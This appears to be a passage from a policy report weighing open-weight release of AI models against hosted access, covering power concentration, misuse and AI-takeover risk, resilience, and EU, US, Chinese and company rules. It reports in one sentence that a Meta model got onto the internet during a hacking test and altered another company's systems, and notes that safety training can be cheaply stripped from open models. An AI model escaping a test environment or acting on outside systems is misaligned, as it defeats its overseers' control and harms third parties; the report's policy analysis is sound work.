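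One three-month hold is unlikely to concentrate power while other companies are publishing similar models. The effect could easily be larger if every leading developer kept its best models private for ten years. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a stronger objection to a general policy of withholding weights than to a short hold on one model.

Analysts can easily leave out the one-time losses that controlled access could cause. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists political capture, a break-in at the provider and widespread service failure. Its baseline sets all of these losses to zero, yet counts the permanence of open release against it. The paper's wider comparisons do vary the figure for these losses.

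### Do open weights prevent it?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Seger also wants people to treat the technology as a public good. Seger was the lead author of a more cautious paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The two positions are compatible because the paper's warning was about the most capable models, and it looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

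Open weights clearly reduce a provider's hold over its customers. Someone with a downloaded model can keep using it after a price rise or a ban, and other companies can compete to host it. There is much less evidence that open weights prevent a few firms or states from gaining lasting power.

The top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, according to the same article. A business that needs a good coding assistant may not mind being a few months behind, since an open model lets it leave an expensive provider. But a few months' lead would matter a great deal if a state or company could turn it into a decisive military advantage or use it to build even better AI.

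The Tony Blair Institute warns that adopting open models does not by itself prevent dependence, because a few firms and countries still control the chips, cloud services and basic software they run on. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. A customer there might be able to move the model to another cloud, but only if one is available and affordable.

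The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly argues that uncritical use of Chinese open models in Europe replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is weaker in one respect, because a Chinese developer can't switch off a copy running in Paris. But the developer can stop publishing new versions, and the old ones will fall behind.

The supply of open models also depends on a few backers. When Jensen Huang left his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, a venture capitalist feared his departure would lead to "a much more concentrated world of model providers", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia soon reinstated him, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

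### Huang and Amodei

Huang had become the best-known defender of open weights in the summer of 2026. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Huang shared a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla.

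The letter argues that open weights lower prices, keep customers from being tied to one supplier and let outsiders look for faults. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but it opposes a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Google and OpenAI signed later, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

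Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. Instead, he wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or crush dissent at home. Amodei considers open weights irrelevant to this fear because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trained in secret for its army and security services. In the reply, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation. Amodei and Seger both worry about concentrated power, but they expect it to come from different sources. Publishing an American company's weights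 might reduce that company's market power without constraining a secret Chinese model.

Huang and Amodei also disagree about who gains more from open weights. Amodei expects attackers to have a strong advantage in biology, because a capable model might help them make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The Hugging Face case doesn't contradict this, because investigators could use GLM-5.2 on their logs immediately, whereas a vaccine would still have to be developed and distributed after a model was downloaded.

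Both positions rely on evidence that may be incomplete or arrive too late. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues for allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. A provider can respond to the first demonstrated harm from a hosted model, but a developer that has released open weights has already lost control of the model by then. Amodei would instead rely on tests before release, which can miss the capability they are meant to detect.

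Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* objects that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei worries about were never customers. Anthropic's own cases contradict the second claim. The 2025 espionage campaign ran on Claude accounts, which Anthropic banned.

Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) pointed out that cheaper models could leave customers with more to spend on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this is the goal.

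### Deaths from misuse against the risk of a takeover

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Ryan Greenblatt concludes that open weights would probably reduce the risk of an AI takeover enough to outweigh about 100,000 expected deaths a year from misuse. Part of the reduction would come from safety research, because outsiders can retrain an open model however they like, remove its refusals and study its internals. Greenblatt also expects wider awareness of AI's abilities to make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power.

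The essay puts the expected deaths from AI takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Greenblatt's estimate for misuse is about 100,000 deaths a year, so open weights would only have to reduce the larger toll by about 0.006% to offset each year of misuse.

That is a very small effect, so the conclusion is less secure than it might seem. Greenblatt notes that outsiders could also use open weights to make AI generally more capable, which would probably be bad. If that raised the risk of a takeover slightly more than the safety research lowered it, open weights would cause deaths and also make a takeover more likely. Nobody has measured either effect. The conclusion also depends on Greenblatt's pessimism about how companies and governments will manage AI. Greenblatt would not accept the deaths if they were likely to manage it well.

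Greenblatt calls it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, has made the decision. Greenblatt also wants developers to remove virology data from training, and guesses that this might cut the risk by half or two thirds.

### Resilience instead of restriction

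Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In November 2026 they argued that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They also want research on ways to reduce risks other than aligning models or limiting their spread.

Faster security patches and better checks on DNA orders have a large advantage over withholding one model, because they work whichever model an attacker uses. Unlike a hold, they still help after someone else publishes a dangerous model or steals one. They also avoid concentrating power in the companies that control access.

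But somebody has to build these defences first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also favours resilience over limits on what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. A developer deciding whether to release a model this month has to consider the defences that exist now.

Resilience and a temporary hold can work together. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A three-month hold is much more useful if a government spends those months strengthening defences than if it treats the hold as a substitute for them.

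### Would access for researchers be enough?

A developer might try to keep most of the benefits of open weights by hosting the model on its own servers and letting approved researchers fine-tune it, use a version without refusals and examine its internal workings. Greenblatt agrees that this would make open weights substantially less valuable.

Ordinary hosted access falls well short of this, which is why CAISI needed special versions of hosted models for its tests. Researchers also depend on the provider to keep the model available. If the provider retires or changes the model, outside researchers can't repeat an old experiment to check the result.

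An independent auditor needs some protection from the company it audits. The company could reject a project that might embarrass it, or close the auditor's account when the findings looked bad. A rule letting an outside body choose the researchers would help, as would a promise from the company to keep old versions of its models running for several years.

Research access can replace much of the safety benefit of open weights but very little of their protection against concentrated power. Even very good research access would not let a hospital use a model while keeping patient records on its own machines, or help a company whose provider had cut it off. It would also leave the provider in control of the model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) worries that an institution controlling access to the best AI may start to see itself as the technology's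 governor, however good its intentions.

### Can a delayed release still happen?

The usual reply to all these losses is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones. This is true of the weights themselves, and it is a good reason to prefer a short hold while a test is under way.

A late release brings less of the benefit, though. Weights released two years late do little for competition, because customers have moved on to better hosted models. Yet any help they give with making a virus may be as dangerous as it would have been at the start. A developer that waits too long could end up with a model hardly worth publishing, even if nobody decided to withhold it permanently.

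The developer may also become unwilling to publish the model. A company that earns money from hosting a model has a reason to keep judging the evidence insufficient, and a new owner or government might forbid the release. Many experts favour staged release, but it spreads access only if the later stages happen.

A developer could make its promise more credible by giving a copy of the weights to an independent body, with instructions to publish them on a set date unless agreed tests showed a danger. The developer would then need evidence to extend the hold. But the body would have to protect its copy from theft, and a government could still order it not to publish.

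## How laws and company policies treat the way a model is released

Few laws require stronger evidence from a developer before it publishes weights than before it hosts a model. Most set the same duties for both, and the US federal government reportedly exempts American open models from the review it offers for closed ones. Regulators often have some power to act after a release, but that power is much more effective on hosted models.

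| Rules | Different treatment for open weights | Evidence before release | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Less paperwork, except for the most capable models | The same testing for every model with "systemic risk" | The European Commission can ask for a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US federal review | A reported exemption for American open models | Voluntary government tests of some closed models | None in the June 2026 order |
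| California, New York and Illinois laws | None | A published safety framework | Incident reports and fines, plus yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| China's rules | Guidance for open-source developers | A security assessment for some public services | Authorities can suspend a service |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it, unless the weights are public and the licence is free and open-source.

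Open models lose the waiver if they have "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list. The provider then has to test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. These duties are the same for hosted and open models, so open models don't have to meet a higher standard of evidence.

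The compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model. A developer that distils a stronger model might stay below 10<sup>25</sup> operations and keep the waiver when it publishes the new model. The Commission could add the model to its list after learning of the danger, but people would already have copies.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to setting a stricter standard. It calls for developers of models with systemic risk to use safeguards that withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. A developer that hosts its model can rely partly on filters and account checks, but one that publishes weights needs a safeguard that stays with the weights, such as training on filtered data, or evidence that even a retrained model is not dangerous. According to Özcan and colleagues, misuse of open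 models is hard to monitor, so the Code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The French developer Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta, then the best-known American publisher of weights, declined to sign it.

If a model poses a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawal is any measure aimed at stopping further supply, and recall is any measure aimed at getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

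A host could carry out either request within hours. A developer of open weights could delete its download page, but it couldn't disable anyone else's copy. Because the definition of recall covers measures "aiming to" achieve a result, the developer might comply with the Commission's recall request simply by asking everyone to delete the files, even though the copies would keep working.

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training ends. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for models due for open release, because the rules are harder to enforce after release. This gives officials time to ask questions, but the developer doesn't need their approval to publish the model.

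Someone who modifies a downloaded model can also become legally responsible for it. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest checking whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less, and MAIAM cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. The modification behind such a copy could fall well below the computing threshold, even though publishing it might greatly increase the risk. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when people modify open models to cause harm.

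### The US federal government

American policy has favoured open weights for several years, under both parties. In 2024 the Biden administration's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor open models and to act if they became more dangerous.

The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan supports open-source AI, leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers, and calls for the government to create good conditions for open models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights.

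In 2026 the administration became more worried about hacking. The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not mention open weights or give any agency the power to recall a model. It also rules out using this review as a basis for mandatory licensing or approval of a model's "publication, release, or distribution".

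Thirty days could be enough for a useful test, since CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release. But the plan that officials showed companies on August 4 would exempt American open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government, people familiar with the plan said in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). An open model might still face review later if its capabilities increased sharply.

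The review covers models that a provider can still repair and exempts those it can't, which is nearly the reverse of the argument for a higher bar. Starting with closed models makes some sense, because they usually reach a new level of hacking ability first, and a government with few testers might want to see the first model at each level. But the exemption also lets a company avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

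Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives an example of the inconsistency in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He writes that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 would get.

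The exemption for open models may not last, since officials told the industry they were considering extending the review to them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Outsiders can't easily check what has changed, because the administration had no plans to publish the rules, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* warned that officials might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to release the framework. In mid-October it was still secret, and which models it covered was still unclear, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

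On September 29 the president and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Because its commitments are voluntary, the accord does not give the government any power to stop a release or order a recall.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts both offering a model through an API and releasing it for download as deployment. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

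The developer can publish that report on the same day as the model. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because a reader who spots a gap in the testing can alert the developer, who can then add a safeguard. If the developer releases the weights that day, the reader's warning comes too late to prevent the release. Requiring developers to publish the report a few weeks before releasing open weights would fix this without changing the tests.

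SB 53 also compares a model's risks with what people could learn without AI. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk from its model's weapons advice by pointing to a rival model that gives the same advice. This avoids the problem of small increases in risk adding up unnoticed from one model to the next.

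Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and can face fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The law gives the state no power to recall a model. A stronger 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. After open-source developers objected, the sponsors limited this duty to copies the developer still controlled, which excluded copies on other people's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

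New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar duty to publish a framework and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law, the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. A yearly audit suits a hosted model because the company can fix the faults an auditor finds. For an open model, the audit can only help the company make better decisions about later releases, unless it covers the company's procedure before it releases the weights.

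Because publishers of open weights seldom learn of misuse, identical reporting duties could also make open models look safer than they are.

### China

China's main binding rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues point out that the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights rather than dangerous new abilities. A company that runs an open model as a chatbot in China may need a security assessment first. Authorities can suspend the service if the company breaks the rules, but this does not affect copies of the model that people run privately, in China or abroad.

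A separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, does single out open models. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it advises model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security duties, and specify prohibited uses.

A list of prohibited uses is the weakest of these measures against a determined attacker. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence banned it. According to Tse and colleagues, people who re-upload modified models to sites such as Hugging Face don't reliably carry over the original restrictions. A licence can still deter a legitimate company, which has a reputation and assets to lose.

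### What export controls can still reach

US export law is stricter with closed models than with open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, as Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Reddie explains the exemption on practical grounds, since nobody can contain weights once they are public. The department does not currently enforce the rule.

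The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a new use of export law because it treated access to a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently held that access to cloud software was not an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also raised doubts about the order's legal basis. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but a user who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model.

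If that reading of the law stands, officials can cut off foreigners' access to a model they could never download, but have no comparable power over published weights. Anthropic could obey the order because it still controlled every authorised copy.

Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The clearest chokepoint is before publication, when one company holds the weights and an order can bind that company. Afterwards, a government can still control some of what people need to run the model. Limits on chips or rented computing could keep many groups from using a very large model such as Kimi K3 well. These limits wouldn't stop people from running a small model on a laptop, and they would also affect people with harmless uses.

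MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety test, and expects the sites that distribute models, including Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, to obey. Critics reply that attackers abroad would download the files elsewhere. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images despite the same problem, and that pushing a model onto the dark web makes it much less attractive to ordinary users. The takedowns after the LLaMA leak support only a modest version of this claim, so such a ban would help mainly against casual misuse.

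An outright American ban on foreign open-weight models would also take away tools that defenders use. An essay in Lawfare opposes such a ban because the models are cheap, companies can run them on their own hardware, and they have proved useful in security work such as Hugging Face's response to its break-in.

American courts might limit any licence requirement as well. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. If courts did treat weights as speech, a rule that required permission before publication would raise the same problem as the order that kept *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge would ask what harm the government feared and how strong its evidence was. A deadline for the licensing decision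 and a right to appeal would help such a rule survive in court, and would also limit how long a false alarm could delay a release.

### The companies' own frameworks

Because governments ask so little about how a model is released, much depends on the companies' own policies. The four best-known American frameworks were all based on how capable a model is, and none of their 2025 editions set a separate, stricter capability threshold for publishing weights.

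OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses the same High and Critical thresholds whether or not the company plans to publish a model's weights. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and the framework's examples include monitoring users and giving trusted users more access. Only someone hosting the model can do these things, so the weights of a High model would be very hard to publish under the framework, though it has no separate rule for open weights. OpenAI came closest to a separate test when it fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss to be harmful, as a check before publishing the original model's weights.

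The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats weights mainly as something to protect from theft. It recommends stronger security as a model's abilities grow, because anyone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards. That is also a reason not to publish the weights of models that need this stronger security. Google does publish the weights of weaker models, in its Gemma family. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it had tested whether people could use the model to create harmful substances and had found a low risk.

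Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so its Responsible Scaling Policy has had little need for a test of open release. Under the version in force when the company launched Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 required filters against weapons misuse and protection of the weights from theft by criminals. The second requirement effectively ruled out publishing the weights of an ASL-3 model.

Meta had published its Llama models for years when it issued its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model at the High threshold until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level, and would halt development of a model at the Critical threshold. The framework applied the same outcomes to any release. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta then published its most advanced models without a public assessment against the framework, which had not promised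 one. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped.

Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller company, already explicitly decides how to release a model. The larger companies could add this step without changing their capability thresholds. They would then have to record why the evidence that justified hosting a model was also strong enough to justify publishing its weights, and outsiders could compare the companies' reasoning.

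### Three proposals for release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, note that developers have no common standard for releasing models. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. The group wants demonstrated safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, to determine how open each release is. Developers would carry out the first assessments, safety institutes and other experts would define the thresholds, and governments would enforce them and prepare society for the models that are released.

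Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework mainly for developers. It sorts models into three zones and compares the danger from a release with society's resilience. A release crosses the framework's threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb.

This approach lets the threshold move in either direction. If people who study open models find and fix problems quickly, Tse and colleagues would allow more capable releases over time. But a developer that publishes weights worldwide cannot choose which countries get them. A model that can help make a virus may be tolerable in a country that screens every DNA order but dangerous in a neighbour that doesn't, and an epidemic could spread between them. For threats that cross borders, the developer would have to judge resilience by the least prepared countries.

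The framework also gives more duties to the companies that distribute and host models, such as checking customers' identities and watching for misuse. It mentions encrypting the weights so that they run only after an authorised decryption step. This could eventually make a recall order effective, because a developer could refuse the key to a model that turned out to be dangerous. Nobody has shown that this works for a leading model, and users would lose much of the independence that open weights give them, because they would need the developer's permission to run their copies.

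MAIAM, by Toh and Jain (2026), leaves less of the decision to developers. It sorts AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. An independent body assigns the tier using four measures: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's area of use, and its purpose together with its safety record. The system goes in the highest tier it reaches on any measure. For example, a model for teaching programming might have modest abilities but be able to work for long periods and act without supervision. Its autonomy would push it towards the top tier, even though its teaching purpose points to the lowest.

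Developers cannot publish the weights of top-tier systems, however good the test results. In the middle tier, a system whose safeguards people can remove gets the narrowest access allowed, or moves up a tier until the developer provides better evidence. Since people can remove most current safeguards from open weights, a strict reading would limit open release mostly to the lowest tier. This would strongly protect against missed capabilities in the best models, but with a high risk of long-lasting false alarms.

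*Responsibility follows control* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. It accepts that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting open weights, but argues that a release should be blocked only on extraordinary evidence, and only for serious dangers that safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent in time.

| Proposal | What decides how open a release can be | Who mainly decides | Open weights for the most capable models |
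|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety | Developers, with outside evaluators and governments | Yes, with credible evidence |
| Tse and colleagues | Risk compared with society's resilience | Developers, with help from hosting platforms | Yes, if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| MAIAM | The highest tier on any of four measures | An independent body | No |
| *Responsibility follows control* | Whether other measures could prevent the danger in time | The developer, unless there is a case for a block | Yes, by default |

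The main disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights private until the developer had good evidence of safety. *Responsibility follows control* would let the release go ahead on the same test results. For a model that might help amateurs make a virus, the worked examples in earlier sections support waiting, at least while a useful test is under way. They give little reason to block the release of an ordinary coding model with several open substitutes.

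### Do the rules bind only domestic developers?

A common objection to any such rule is that foreign developers can ignore it. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would shift the world's users to Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a leading model themselves, so they will build on whichever good models they can download.

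The objection is strong now because many of the best open models are Chinese. If Z.ai or Moonshot is about to publish an equally capable model, an American rule delays attackers by only a few weeks, and American developers lose customers. The rule would achieve more if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of its Chinese rivals' models, because it would preserve the defenders' head start until a comparable foreign model appeared.

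A law can also cover foreign companies. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. MacCarthy wants the United States to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to the American market for all models, open and closed. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), he argues that Chinese models should undergo the same mandatory safety testing as any others.

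Losing a large market under such a rule would hurt even Chinese companies that give their weights away, because they also want to make money by selling services around their models to foreign customers. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this strategy of giving away the weights, selling the rest of the technology and benefiting from customers' dependence to Huawei's expansion in telecoms. The threat of losing the market works only before publication, because a company that complies later can't recall the models it has already released.

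China may also tighten its own rules. According to a discussion on the Sinica Podcast, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was talking with large technology companies about stricter export controls, possibly including controls on transfers of model weights abroad. Such controls could reduce the supply of open models worldwide. But their purpose might be commercial or strategic, and a model that China kept for itself could still be dangerous.

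In another Lawfare essay, MacCarthy rejects the assumption that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't, and suggests that the two countries cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as their police already do against online child abuse networks and scam centres. A shared test of whether models can help with biological weapons would be a good candidate, because an epidemic could kill people in both countries whichever country's model helped start it. Agreeing on hacking would be harder, since both governments use hacking themselves.
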